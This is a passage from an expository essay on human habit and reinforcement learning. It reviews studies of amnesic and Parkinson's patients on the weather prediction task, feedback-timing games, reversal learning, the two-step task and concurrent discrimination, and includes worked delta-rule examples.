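The delta rule can keep such a tally. Give each card a weight w that starts at zero, and let positive weights stand for sun and negative weights for rain. The learner's forecast V is the sum of the weights of the cards on the screen. The outcome r is 1 for sun and −1 for rain. After each trial, the learner changes the weight of every card on the screen by the same amount:

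w ← w + α(r − V)

With α = 0.1, the first five trials might go like this:

| Trial | Cards shown | Forecast V | Weather | Error r − V | Squares after | Diamonds after | Triangles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | squares | 0 | sun | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | squares, diamonds | 0.10 | sun | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | triangles | 0 | rain | −1 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 4 | squares, diamonds, triangles | 0.18 | rain | −1.18 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
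| 5 | squares | 0.07 | sun | 0.93 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.22 |

On the fourth trial the learner predicts sun, which is the better answer because that combination of cards brings sun 60% of the time. It rains instead. The answer still counts as correct, but the learner lowers the weights of all three cards. Because sun usually follows the squares card, its weight soon recovers, regaining most of the loss on the fifth trial.

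With a small step size and enough trials, the weights settle near 0.71 for squares, 0.16 for diamonds, −0.16 for circles and −0.71 for triangles. A learner who then answers "sun" whenever the total is positive gives the better answer to all 12 scored combinations. The learner needs only these four weights and no memory of individual trials, so the game looked well suited to amnesic patients.

In this calculation, r stands for the weather, not a reward. A learner could instead estimate the points each key earns and would get the same information, because with only two keys, a frown after one means the other was right.

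### Six minutes of normal learning

Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994), in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, tested patients on three tasks of this kind, each with its own set of cues. The patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as the controls, but after about 50 trials the controls did better. Knowlton and colleagues think this is because declarative memory starts to help with longer training.

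Fifty trials take just over six minutes, so a patient who noticed that squares tended to predict sun could perhaps remember this for that long by repeating it. To check, the experimenters interrupted a game for five minutes. When play resumed, both groups still clearly benefited from their earlier practice. This is good evidence against rehearsal if the patients were doing something else during the break, but weaker if they could keep thinking about the cards.

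Another difficulty is that amnesia can result from damage outside the medial temporal lobe. *Impaired probabilistic category learning in hypoxic subjects with hippocampal damage* (Hopkins, Myers and colleagues, 2004) reports that scans had confirmed hippocampal damage in only three of the eight patients in the 1994 study. Two had Korsakoff's disease, which damages a different region deep in the brain, and one had damage to the thalamus. Another had no visible damage, and the last declined a scan.

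### Patients with hippocampal damage

Hopkins and colleagues recruited nine people who had become amnesic after their brains were deprived of oxygen, for example through cardiac arrest or carbon monoxide poisoning. All nine had damage to the hippocampus on both sides, and the researchers found no sign of damage elsewhere. Seven of them played the weather game for 200 trials. Six months later, eight played a version with the same structure but a different story, in which a Mr Potato Head toy wants either vanilla or chocolate ice cream, and a hat, a moustache, glasses and a bow tie replace the cards. As many healthy people as patients played each game.

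The patients averaged 61.6% correct in the weather game, and the controls averaged 83.8%. In the ice cream game, the averages were 59.8% and 76.8%. In the last 50 trials of the weather game, all seven controls scored at least 65%, but only three patients did. The difference between the groups was already significant within the first 50 trials of the ice cream game. It would have been significant that early in the weather game too, if not for one control who started out below 50%.

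These results seem to contradict those of 1994, but the two studies differed in more than the patients' injuries. Participants in the earlier study were over 63 on average, and the new patients were about 41. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that older controls may have performed poorly enough to hide a deficit in the patients. The new games were also slightly easier, with odds of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% for the four cues.

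The two groups of patients scored much the same, about 65% in one study and 60% in the other, and most of the discrepancy comes from the controls. Age doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the controls in Knowlton and colleagues' Huntington's study, whose average age was 49, reached only about 70% after 150 trials of the original game. The easier odds don't fully explain it either. *Probabilistic categorization* (Meeter, Radics and colleagues, 2007) describes 30 university students who played with those odds and reached about 80% by the end of 200 trials. The seven controls in the Hopkins study averaged more than that over the whole session, including the trials when they were still learning, so they were probably an unusually strong group.

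Even so, the patients had easier odds than those of 1994 and did no better, and they were behind again six months later. Some of the deficit is probably real. It is less certain that losing the hippocampus caused it, because a lack of oxygen can do damage that scans don't detect. Hopkins and colleagues think it unlikely that the basal ganglia were damaged. If they were, the patients had lost part of the system that supposedly learns habits.

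*A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (Sučević, Schapiro and Zeithamova, 2023) similarly describes wider evidence that amnesic patients with hippocampal damage tend to be only partly impaired at learning categories. This may be because the hippocampus helps to set up representations of the cues, which other regions then link to answers.

### How little a player needs to know

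A player can score 65% while knowing very little, so that score doesn't show that someone has partly learned the four weights. In 2002 Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers compared healthy people's answers with those of imaginary players who followed fixed strategies, and found that most people's answers fitted one of a few simple strategies. Hopkins and colleagues did the same with their patients and worked out the highest score that each strategy could earn. The table gives their figures for the second, third and fourth strategies in the 2004 version. The other figures follow from how often each combination appeared.

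| Strategy | Highest score, original version | Highest score, 2004 version |
|---|---|---|
| Know the answers for the two strong cards when they appear alone, and guess otherwise | 65% | 60% |
| Know the answers for all four cards when they appear alone, and guess otherwise | 75% | 65% |
| Answer by whether one strong card is present, and ignore the rest | 87% | 90% |
| Give the better answer to every combination | 100% | 100% |

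A patient in 1994 could therefore have scored 65% by learning only that squares alone meant sun and triangles alone meant rain. The 2004 patients' average scores were also close to what this strategy would produce.

Most of those patients' answers best fitted a strategy of knowing the single cards and guessing at combinations, while the controls used a wider range of strategies. This doesn't show how the patients learned the single cards. They may have memorised "triangles, rain" as a fact. But a delta-rule learner that kept a separate estimate for each card or combination would also learn the strong single cards early, because in the original game they appeared more often than any other card or combination and were among the most reliable predictors.

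Meeter, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *Strategies in probabilistic categorization*, refined this analysis by defining 14 strategies and fitting them to runs of 24 answers, which let them estimate when a player switched. When they reanalysed the Hopkins data, they found little difference between patients and controls until about trial 40. The controls then moved to more complex strategies. The patients fell back to no recognisable strategy as often as they switched to a new one, which suggested that they were losing track of what they had tried and how it had turned out.

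If so, the early success of amnesic patients may depend a good deal on working memory. A patient could try a rule, find that it mostly works, and remember it for a few minutes before forgetting it. This would be small-scale deliberation, and it might leave no cached policy behind.

On the habit account, the patients were gradually adjusting four weights, so they should have kept improving over the 200 trials. But their scores did not rise significantly from one block of 50 trials to the next. Neither did the controls' scores, so the data from these small groups may have been too noisy to show improvement. The patients got about 75% right in the last ten trials of each game, but both games presented the combinations in the same fixed order, and those ten trials may have been easy.

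### The reverse pattern in Parkinson's disease

The best evidence for a separate habit system comes from people who can remember playing the game but have trouble learning it. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, gave the game to amnesic patients and to Parkinson's patients without dementia. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply the striatum with dopamine. The amnesic patients learned normally but remembered very little about the session. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session but did not improve over 50 trials.

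Researchers call this crossed pattern a *double dissociation*. The Parkinson's patients failed at the game despite having better memory than the amnesic patients, which suggests that the amnesic patients' success wasn't due to the game being too easy to reveal a deficit. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that people have two learning systems that work in parallel, and that the striatum is essential for the slow learning of associations typical of habits.

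Later results are less clear. Huntington's disease kills cells in the striatum itself, and 13 patients with the disease were still performing at chance after 150 trials in a study by Knowlton and colleagues. But they also did worse than the 12 controls on questions about the session, so their problem wasn't confined to habit learning. Meeter and colleagues cite later studies in which patients with Parkinson's disease did better than chance but learned more slowly than controls.

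Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning*, tried to find out which part of the task gives Parkinson's patients trouble. Knowlton and her colleagues had assumed it was the uncertain odds, but Shohamy's team suspected the feedback, so they made two versions of the ice cream game. In one, 13 patients and 13 controls guessed what each customer wanted, and each right guess dropped coins into a tip jar on the screen. In the other, 15 patients and 15 controls watched 100 customers who were already holding their ice creams, then took a test without feedback. The patients did worse than the controls when they learned by guessing, but not when they learned by watching.

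Both versions revealed the flavour each customer wanted, but the guessing version added a choice and a payoff. The result therefore suggests that the striatum matters most when people learn from the consequences of their own choices, as direct reinforcement requires.

The comparison has weaknesses. Shohamy and colleagues excluded the 18 of 56 participants who scored below 60% at the end, a similar proportion from each group. All the patients were taking L-dopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of losing dopamine. The experiment also included no amnesic patients, so we can't tell from it whether they learn by the route that Parkinson's disease impairs.

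Price (2005), in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, gives another possible explanation, that Parkinson's patients struggle with the weather game because they are worse at finding rules, not because they can't form habits. Healthy older adults also did poorly at the game, and people's accuracy was related to their working memory, ability to test hypotheses and awareness of how the game worked. Only the Parkinson's patients did poorly at a second task, which seemed to rely on implicit learning, and accuracy on that task was related to none of these measures.

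If this were right, damage to the frontal lobes should impair performance too, because people use them to test rules. Patients with frontal damage performed satisfactorily in the 1996 study, and Meeter and colleagues cite a later study that also found no effect. But they also cite brain imaging that suggests the prefrontal cortex is involved, and an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of that region improved performance.

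### Whether players know what they have learned

The case for a separate habit system also depends on the patients being unaware of what they had learned, and the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The memory test in the Huntington's study had eight multiple-choice questions about things like the screen layout and the testing procedure. Shohamy and colleagues describe the 1996 test in similar terms. Someone could fail such questions and still know that squares usually mean sun.

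Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, asked healthy players more directly how important each card was, and compared what they said with the weights that their predictions implied. They estimated those weights by *rolling regression*, which calculates the card weights that best predict a run of 50 responses, then moves along one trial and repeats the calculation. In three experiments, people accurately described both the odds and their own way of judging. Lagnado's team also think that the simple strategies are largely an illusion, because someone who is slowly learning four weights will at some point respond mainly to the strongest cards and look like someone following a rule.

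Meeter and colleagues compared the two analyses by using each to predict a student's next answer from the previous 30. Neither did very well, and their error rates were about the same, at roughly 30% of trials. Both also predicted the same students well and the same students badly. The group's average weights grew smoothly, but individual students' weights often jumped, usually at about the point where the other analysis found a change of strategy. These jumps were more common than gradual learning would produce, which supports the idea that students followed rules, though Meeter and colleagues admit that the method might have created some of the jumps.

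Speekenbrink, Channon and Shanks made a more direct challenge in *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008). They found that amnesic patients and controls learned in indistinguishable ways, and that both groups had good explicit knowledge of the odds. In their view, a single learning system can explain the results without a special habit system, and the controls' later advantage comes from a difference in learning rate.

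One reply is that awareness is a poor guide to which system did the learning. Reber objects to defining implicit learning as learning outside awareness, since people often gain implicit and explicit knowledge at once. A player might discover what the cards mean by noticing which key feels right. This reply makes almost any evidence of awareness compatible with two systems, so it needs support from experiments that disrupt one kind of learning without affecting the other.

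Such experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes to performance of the weather prediction task*, Price (2009) found that a manipulation meant to disrupt explicit learning substantially reduced healthy players' accuracy, while one meant to disrupt implicit learning had no effect on it. Price concluded that the game is not an effective tool for studying nondeclarative learning.

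In a 2006 study that Meeter and colleagues describe, Karin Foerde and colleagues obtained a different result. They gave healthy people a second task to do while playing. In a later test without feedback, people did equally well on what they had learned with and without the distraction, but they had less explicit knowledge of what they had learned while distracted. Activity in the medial temporal lobe predicted how well people did after undistracted learning, and activity in the basal ganglia predicted how well they did after distracted learning. Healthy people may therefore be able to learn the game in two ways and normally rely more on the explicit one.

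The dispute matters less to the deliberation view than to memory research. A person can know that squares mean sun without having worked out what to do. The learner described by Lagnado and colleagues follows the odds trial by trial and is aware of the result, but could still be using the delta rule. Someone who invents a rule, tries it and replaces it when it fails is closer to learning through deliberation. The evidence about strategies therefore bears more directly on the origin of habits than the evidence about awareness.

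### Caching, teachers, reward and ordinary players

It isn't clear whether the amnesic patients stored a cached policy. The benefit that survived a five-minute break is some evidence that they did, but none of these studies tested whether the old answers would persist after the points became worthless or the cards came to predict the opposite weather. At best, the patients' behaviour is a habit in the memory-research sense, and whether it is also one in the conditioning sense remains untested.

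A deliberative teacher could not have worked out the answers by reasoning alone. But a session is short, so a patient could have formed a simple rule and kept it in mind while acting on it. If so, we would expect roughly what happened after trial 40, when patients fell back to no strategy. Testing patients after a long delay, with no feedback from the first trial onward, would have been much more informative.

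It is also unclear whether the patients learned from reward. Every trial showed the actual weather, so a patient could have learned to predict it without caring about points or smiling faces. The experiments with Parkinson's patients suggest that choosing and getting feedback engage the striatum in a way that watching does not. This supports the idea that people can learn by direct reinforcement, but it doesn't show that amnesic patients did so in this task.

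Ordinary players seem to learn partly by rules, and with longer training they do better than the patients. Foerde's experiment comes close to testing the claim about healthy adults, because people learned equally well while another task took up their attention. But the experiment used only four cards and two keys, so defenders of the claim can accept that people pick up simple associations without much thought and still hold that driving or touch-typing has to begin with deliberate practice.

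## Amnesic patients choosing between rewarded symbols

The weather game requires players to combine up to three cards, which may be part of why amnesic patients have trouble with it. In a simpler game, the player sees one symbol at a time and chooses between two answers, one of which usually wins. This can be learned with the delta rule, using one running estimate for each answer. If the striatum can learn from reward without the hippocampus, amnesic patients should do well. They did well in some experiments but not in others, which included some of the same patients.

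### Immediate and delayed feedback

In 2013 Karin Foerde, Elizabeth Race and colleagues asked amnesic patients to learn which flower each of four butterflies preferred. Palombo, Hayes and colleagues (2019) describe the game in *Hippocampal contributions to value-based learning*. Each butterfly was a single colour. The player picked a flower and then learned whether the choice was right, though even the best choice was sometimes wrong. The patients learned as well as healthy people when feedback was immediate, but less well when it came a few seconds later.

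Parkinson's patients had shown the opposite pattern. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, found that these patients had trouble learning when feedback came after one second but not when it came after seven. In brain scans of healthy people, the striatum was active during learning from immediate feedback and the hippocampus during learning from delayed feedback. Foerde, Braun and Shohamy (2012) later found that Parkinson's patients had enhanced memory for the feedback events they were slow to learn from. Their hippocampus may have been compensating for the damaged striatum.

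The effect of the delay helps rule out the possibility that patients learned by deliberately guessing a pairing, such as that the blue butterfly liked the red flower, then keeping it in mind and checking it against the feedback. Amnesic patients can usually hold a short phrase in mind for several seconds, so a delay of that length shouldn't have hurt this kind of learning much. It did hurt their learning, which suggests that they learned in some other way when feedback was immediate. This is better evidence for direct reinforcement in amnesia than the weather game, but it isn't conclusive, because a patient's attention may wander during a delay, and because with two flowers to choose from, "wrong" also reveals the right answer.

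Researchers disagree about how long feedback can be delayed before the striatum can no longer learn from it. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* describes a 2003 experiment in which healthy people learned to sort items into categories when feedback came after half a second, but showed no sign of learning when it came after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. *The effect of feedback timing on category learning and feedback processing* (2024) places the shift from the striatum to the medial temporal lobe at delays of 3.5 seconds or more. The shift may also be incomplete, since *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites evidence that a brain-wave response to better-than-expected results appears with both immediate and delayed feedback.

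### Four symbols and 144 trials

In *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia*, Palombo, Patt and colleagues (2021) gave a game to six amnesic patients and 14 healthy controls. On each trial, the player saw one of four abstract symbols beside the number 10. The symbol hid another number, and the player had four seconds to choose the larger of the two. Two of the symbols hid a number above 10 on 75% of trials, and the other two hid a number below 10 on 75% of trials. After a correct choice, a picture of a dollar bill appeared with the words "You win!", although the players' pay didn't depend on their choices.

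Training consisted of three blocks of 48 trials. Immediately afterwards, players took a test without feedback, in which they saw two symbols side by side and picked the one they associated with numbers above 10. The table shows how often each group gave the better answer.

| | First block | Second block | Third block | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 51% | 53% | 63% | 53% |
| Controls | 55% | 68% | 77% | 83% |

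The patients had learned something by the third block, when three of the six did better than chance, as did 11 of the 14 controls. Their score on the final test could reflect guessing, but they may still have remembered what they learned. The number 10 was always on the right during training, so players could have learned only which key to press for each symbol. They would then have had no suitable response to a pair of symbols, whereas players who had stored the value of choosing each symbol could have compared the two values. The test therefore measured how flexibly players could use their learning as well as how much they had kept.

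Palombo and colleagues fitted the delta rule and the softmax formula to each player's choices. In the third block, the median learning rate α was 0.06 for patients and 0.12 for controls. The median β, which measures how consistently a player picks the answer with the higher value, was 1.4 for patients and 2.3 for controls.

To see what these rates do, suppose two learners each start with an expected value of 0.5 for the better answer to a symbol. Both give that answer all 12 times the symbol appears in a block. The outcomes repeat in the order win, win, lose, win, for a total of nine wins and three losses.

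| Times the symbol has appeared | Expected value with α = 0.06 | Expected value with α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Twelve wins in a row would have raised the slower learner's value to 0.76 and the faster learner's to 0.89, and 12 losses would have lowered them to 0.24 and 0.11. If the other answer's value is still 0.5 after the mixed sequence, the slower learner, using the patients' β, will give the better answer 54% of the time. The faster learner, using the controls' β, will give it 60% of the time. The real players scored higher than this in the third block, but they had already seen each symbol 24 times by then.

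On this account, the patients had a lower learning rate but might have caught up if the game had gone on longer. With enough practice, both learners' estimates would settle around 0.75, and the slower learner's would fluctuate less.

The fitted learning rates are uncertain, and they differed reliably between the groups only in the first block. Palombo and colleagues take this early difference as evidence that the controls didn't do better simply because they could consciously remember earlier trials. Knowlton and her colleagues had explained the controls' advantage in the weather game that way, but that advantage appeared only after about 50 trials. The argument is fairly weak, because both groups were close to guessing in the first block of the symbol game, and the fitted model described the patients' results there only slightly better than assuming they guessed at random. One also can't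 tell from a learning rate which memory system produced it, because someone who remembers a win and repeats the answer will look like a fast delta-rule learner.

The timing of the feedback is a more serious complication. After each choice, a black frame surrounded the selected item for three seconds before the hidden number appeared. Foerde's patients had learned poorly when feedback came a few seconds late, so the delay might explain the new deficit too. Three seconds is longer than the shortest delay at which healthy people failed to learn in the 2003 experiment, but shorter than the 3.5 seconds proposed in 2024. The frame reminded patients of their choice, but this might not help if the striatum needs the reward to follow the action closely. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the game with feedback after about half a second. Until then, the result is weak evidence that people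 need the hippocampus to learn from prompt rewards.

### Why the same patients might learn one game and not another

The 2019 experiment seems to show that patients fail even without a delay. Palombo and colleagues showed seven amnesic patients and 16 controls six cartoon figures in patterned jumpsuits and asked whether each figure would win money. Three figures won 75% of the time, and the other three won 25% of the time. In the last of three blocks, none of the patients beat chance, but 13 of the controls did. With only four figures, one patient reached 83%, but the patients as a group still did worse than a new group of controls.

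Palombo and colleagues call the feedback in this game immediate. After the decision screen, the figure appeared alone for 0.4 seconds before the result. When healthy students played the game in a scanner, the decision screen stayed up for a fixed 2.1 seconds, as Patt, Palombo and colleagues (2022) report in *Hippocampal Contribution to Probabilistic Feedback Learning*. The patients had up to four seconds to answer. If their screen also stayed up for the full time, a patient who answered after one second waited 3.4 seconds for the result. If the screen disappeared as soon as the patient answered, the wait was only 0.4 seconds, and delay can't explain the failure.

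Judging by their injuries and memory scores, all six patients in the 2021 study had also taken part in the 2019 study, so the two studies are not independent. Some of the patients in the 2019 study had also played the butterfly game. This overlap makes it less likely that different injuries explain the conflicting results, so the differences between the games deserve more attention.

One difference is that participants had to learn the values of the cartoon figures and abstract symbols, whereas with the butterflies they only had to learn which flowers went with them. Palombo and colleagues think the hippocampus may be especially important for learning values. They also suggest that patients may have needed it to tell the intricate jumpsuit patterns apart. The 2021 study counts somewhat against this second explanation, because the patients still had trouble with much simpler symbols.

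The butterflies' colours were also easier to name. Palombo and colleagues argue that conscious memory should therefore have mattered more in the butterfly game, yet the patients managed without it. But colour names could also help someone with good working memory and poor long-term memory, who could silently repeat "blue, red flower". Delayed feedback impaired the patients' learning, which suggests that they didn't rely mainly on repeating names, but nobody has tested whether naming helped by giving them nameable and unnameable symbols in the same game.

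Another possibility is that people can learn these games in two ways without forming a plan. Patt and colleagues used the 30 students' scans and answers to compare two versions of the delta rule. The *reinforcement* version learns how often each answer turns out to be right. The *observation* version learns how often each figure wins, regardless of the student's answers. Suppose a student expects a figure to win half the time and answers "no", and the figure doesn't win. The reinforcement version has an error of +0.5 because the answer was right, while the observation version has an error of −0.5 because the figure did worse than expected.

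On average, the two versions fitted the students' choices equally well. The hippocampus was more active when the observation version fitted better. The striatum was not more active when the reinforcement version fitted better, although it should have been if it handled only reinforcement and the hippocampus only observation. Activity in the hippocampus also tracked the reinforcement errors, so Patt and colleagues suggest that the two systems work together.

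Observational learning produces knowledge that a planner could use, but it is not a form of deliberation, and neither is knowing that squares mean sun.

### What happens when the winning answer changes

If patients learn a game and the winning answers then switch, their mistakes can reveal whether they were using a cached policy. Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Hippocampal and Basal Ganglia Contributions to Probabilistic Learning and Reversal*, tried this with nine people with hippocampal damage from a lack of oxygen, 13 people with Parkinson's disease, and healthy controls for each group. Players saw three pictures in the windows of a slot machine and guessed whether it would pay out black or white coins. A player who attended to any single picture could get 80% right, while the combination of all three predicted the colour perfectly.

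The amnesic and Parkinson's patients both learned normally at first. Then, without warning, each picture began to predict the opposite colour. The Parkinson's patients coped by learning about a different picture, while the amnesic patients kept using the same picture and giving the same answer.

This is much clearer evidence of a cached policy than the weather game offers, but the delta rule doesn't fully explain it. Suppose a patient had learned to answer "black" to one picture, and that answer had a value of 0.8. After the switch, it wins only 20% of the time. Even with a learning rate of 0.06, its value would on average fall below 0.5 after the picture had appeared about a dozen times. Simple reward learning should therefore have corrected the mistake fairly soon, so something else must have kept the patients' policy rigid. Shohamy and colleagues think the hippocampus helps people adapt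 what they have learned to new circumstances. The amnesic patients also did worse than their controls on tests of frontal-lobe function, which could contribute to this rigidity.

The Iowa Gambling Task is a stricter test of learning from reward. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay large wins but lose money over time, while the other two pay smaller wins but make a profit. Drawing from one deck doesn't show what another would have paid, so players can't learn the right choice from a single result. In 2006 Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans reported that one profoundly amnesic patient succeeded at this task, but in 2009 Rupa Gupta and colleagues reported that a group of patients with hippocampal damage did not come to prefer the profitable decks. The successful patient shows that severe amnesia doesn't always prevent this kind of learning. But amnesic patients differ in how much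 of the hippocampus survives, so a single case can't show that the hippocampus is unnecessary for it.

### Whether the hippocampus is a deliberative teacher

If deliberation trains habits, amnesic patients could learn poorly from reward because the damage has removed that training. Whether this explanation holds depends on what the hippocampus contributes, because a brain region can help with learning without carrying out deliberation.

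The hippocampus may simply bridge the gap between an action and its reward. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* (2025) cites the proposal that the hippocampus binds together events that are separated in space or time. In the butterfly game, this would mean keeping a record of the butterfly and the chosen flower until the feedback arrived. The reward would still supply the information about whether the choice was good, so a hippocampus that only bridges delays is not training habits through deliberation.

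People may also choose by recalling particular rewards. Palombo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which a model that used memories of individual trials predicted people's choices better than one that used a running average. Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in neurosurgical patients for *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, and found that the patients remembered an image better if the reward tied to it had been larger than expected. People therefore seem to remember well the events that a learner would most want to recall.

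Choices based on remembered wins are harder to classify. A player who remembers winning with a symbol and chooses it again is only repeating what worked, like a patient who silently rehearses which button was rewarded. Recall is closer to deliberation when the player combines several memories to predict the result of something they haven't tried.

Of the hippocampus's possible contributions, planning would most clearly make it a deliberative teacher. Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, studied planning with the *two-step task*. The player first chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a purple planet 70% of the time and to a red planet 30% of the time, and the other has the opposite odds. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, each with its own slowly changing chance of giving a reward.

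The task is designed to reveal planning after an unusual flight. Suppose every alien has an expected value of 0.5. The player takes the ship that usually goes to the purple planet, but lands on the red one and gets a reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free learner raises the value of that ship from 0.5 to 0.6 and is more likely to take it again. A planner raises the value of the red planet to 0.6 instead, then works out the value of each ship from where it usually goes:

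Usually purple: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Usually red: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches ships, even though the first one led to a reward.

Vikbladh and colleagues gave 200 trials of this task to 19 healthy people and 19 people whose epilepsy surgery had removed the front part of one temporal lobe, including more than half of the hippocampus on that side. The healthy people mixed the two strategies about evenly, while the patients relied more on model-free choice. Patients with more damage to the right hippocampus had a larger planning deficit, even after accounting for total lesion size. The groups earned about the same number of rewards, but the task is designed so that planning hardly affects earnings.

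In a more detailed analysis, Vikbladh and colleagues estimated that model-free learning was stronger in the patients than in the controls. If the model-free system learned mainly from the planner, damage to the planner should have weakened both. This is limited evidence that model-free learning doesn't depend on planning, because the patients still had one intact hippocampus and the differences between the groups were only just statistically significant. The task also doesn't always detect planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a 2025 study of people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, used a version of the task and found no sign of model-based planning in either the patients or the controls.

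A loss of planning also can't easily explain why patients do badly with single symbols, because those games have only one step, which leaves little to plan. Some planning probably doesn't depend on the hippocampus, since Vikbladh and colleagues note that rats with hippocampal lesions perform almost normally in lever-pressing tests of goal-directed behaviour.

The hippocampus may instead supply the categories that reward learning uses. A learner must first determine which moments count as the same situation before the delta rule can update the value of an action in that situation. In 1993 Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers proposed a model in which a hippocampal network learns to represent cues as more alike when they occur together and as more distinct when they predict different things. A second network, which stands for other brain regions, learns to copy these representations and links them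 to responses.

Recordings from rats give this idea some support. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports that after hippocampal lesions, dopamine neurons no longer signalled reward prediction errors when rewards changed, but still responded roughly normally to cues that predicted reward. The researchers could account for this with a model in which the lesion stopped the rats from distinguishing between blocks of the experiment.

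Suppose a cue brings three drops of juice in one block and one drop in the next. A learner that treats the blocks as separate situations will learn to expect a different amount in each, so its errors will be large when the blocks change and small once it has adjusted. A learner that lumps them together will expect about two drops throughout, so the size of its errors will vary much less. If damage to the hippocampus similarly weakens the signal that a reward has changed, this might help explain why the amnesic patients kept giving their old answers at the slot machine, although the rats and the patients did very different tasks.

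In Gluck and Myers's model, the hippocampus trains another network to represent situations. This resembles distillation because one network copies what another has computed. But the right action still has to be learned from rewards, so the hippocampus is not a deliberative teacher. If the model is right, some amnesic patients may learn poorly from reward even though deliberation never trained their habits, because the damage has left them with poorer categories to associate with rewards.

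## Two patients who learned eight object pairs they could not remember

The games with butterflies, cartoon figures and symbols were short, and even the best answer was sometimes wrong. An amnesic patient who can learn from feedback might need far more practice and more consistent feedback before the learning shows. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire published an experiment that ran for months and kept the right answers the same throughout.

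The two patients, E.P. and G.P., had large lesions of the medial temporal lobe and almost no ability to form new declarative memories. Their task was *concurrent discrimination*, which researchers have used for more than 50 years to study memory in mammals, according to Clark and Squire's *Similarity in Form and Function of the Hippocampus*. The patient sees two objects side by side, picks one up and turns it over to find the word "correct" or "incorrect" on its base. There are eight pairs, and in each pair the same object is always correct, whether it is on the left or the right. Each session has 40 trials, with each pair appearing five times in a mixed order.

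Four healthy controls learned all the pairs within three sessions. E.P. scored 45% in his first session and 85% in his 36th, 18 weeks later. G.P. went from 55% to 92.5% in 28 sessions over 14 weeks. Their scores fluctuated, and E.P. first reached 95% after seeing each pair about 150 times, G.P. after about 130.

At the start of each session, the experimenters asked the two men about the objects and about earlier visits, and neither ever remembered anything. But as the weeks went by, both readily picked up an object from each pair and turned it over without being told what to do on each trial. H.M. had reached for the handle of the robot arm in much the same way.

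### Changing the task after training

Once the patients had learned the pairs, Bayley's team changed the task to find out what kind of knowledge they had.

| Test | E.P. | G.P. |
|---|---|---|
| First training session | 45% | 55% |
| Last training session | 85% | 92.5% |
| Sorting all 16 objects | 56% | 50% |
| Correct objects in new pairings | 85% | 75% |
| Original pairs, with no instructions | 95% | 100% |

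In the sorting test, the experimenters put all 16 objects on a table, explained that some of them had always been correct, and asked the patient to move those to one side. Controls scored 95%, while E.P. and G.P. did no better than chance. Immediately afterwards, the two men saw the objects in pairs again and did well, even though they now had to name the side they wanted instead of reaching. Seventeen days later, both men again failed the sorting test and did well with the pairs.

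The patients could name the correct side, which shows that they had not simply learned a particular arm movement. Such learning was unlikely anyway, because the correct object kept changing sides.

The new pairings show more about what the patients had stored. Suppose the key is always the correct choice over the comb, and the cup over the sponge. A learner that stores a value for each object would give the key and the cup high values and the comb and the sponge low ones, so it should do about as well when the key appears with the sponge as it did with the original pairs. A learner that stores only a choice for each pair, such as taking the key when it appears with the comb, would have to guess. The patients' scores of 85% and 75% fall between these predictions. They had apparently learned a good deal about the individual objects, but either some of their knowledge was tied to the pairs or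 the unfamiliar combinations distracted them.

If the patients had a value for each object, it is puzzling that they couldn't use these values to sort the objects. Perhaps such values affect behaviour only when two objects compete to be chosen. Or perhaps the patients took the sorting test as a question about the past, found that they remembered nothing, and guessed. Clark and Squire emphasise how rigid the knowledge was, and contrast it with declarative memory, which people can use in many ways. This rigidity is good evidence of a cached policy, since the patients could readily give the right answers in the situation they had practised but not in the sorting test.

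### H.M.'s failure with ten pairs

Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, had already tried a similar task with H.M. and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used ten pairs of household objects, such as a sponge and a toy boat, and hid a dime under one object in each pair. If H.M. chose the wrong object, the experimenter moved the other one to show him the dime. He went through all ten pairs six times a day, with a break of an hour or two between rounds.

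In the first experiment, he pointed to his choice. Monkeys reach for the object when they do this task, and the researchers wondered whether a habit needs that movement, so in the second and third experiments he reached out and moved the object. P.N., a 62-year-old woman whose amnesia was about as severe as his, also did the third experiment.

| | Days of testing | Score on first day | Score on last day |
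|---|---|---|---|
| H.M., pointing | 6 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| H.M., reaching | 6 | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| H.M., reaching, six months later | 7 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| P.N., reaching | 6 | 36.7% | 46.7% |

Only H.M.'s improvement in the second experiment was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 4% of the time, but would produce at least one in three experiments about one time in nine. Healthy controls went from guessing to 90% correct in a single day. Hood and colleagues concluded that the task, as researchers usually give it, does not measure habit learning in people.

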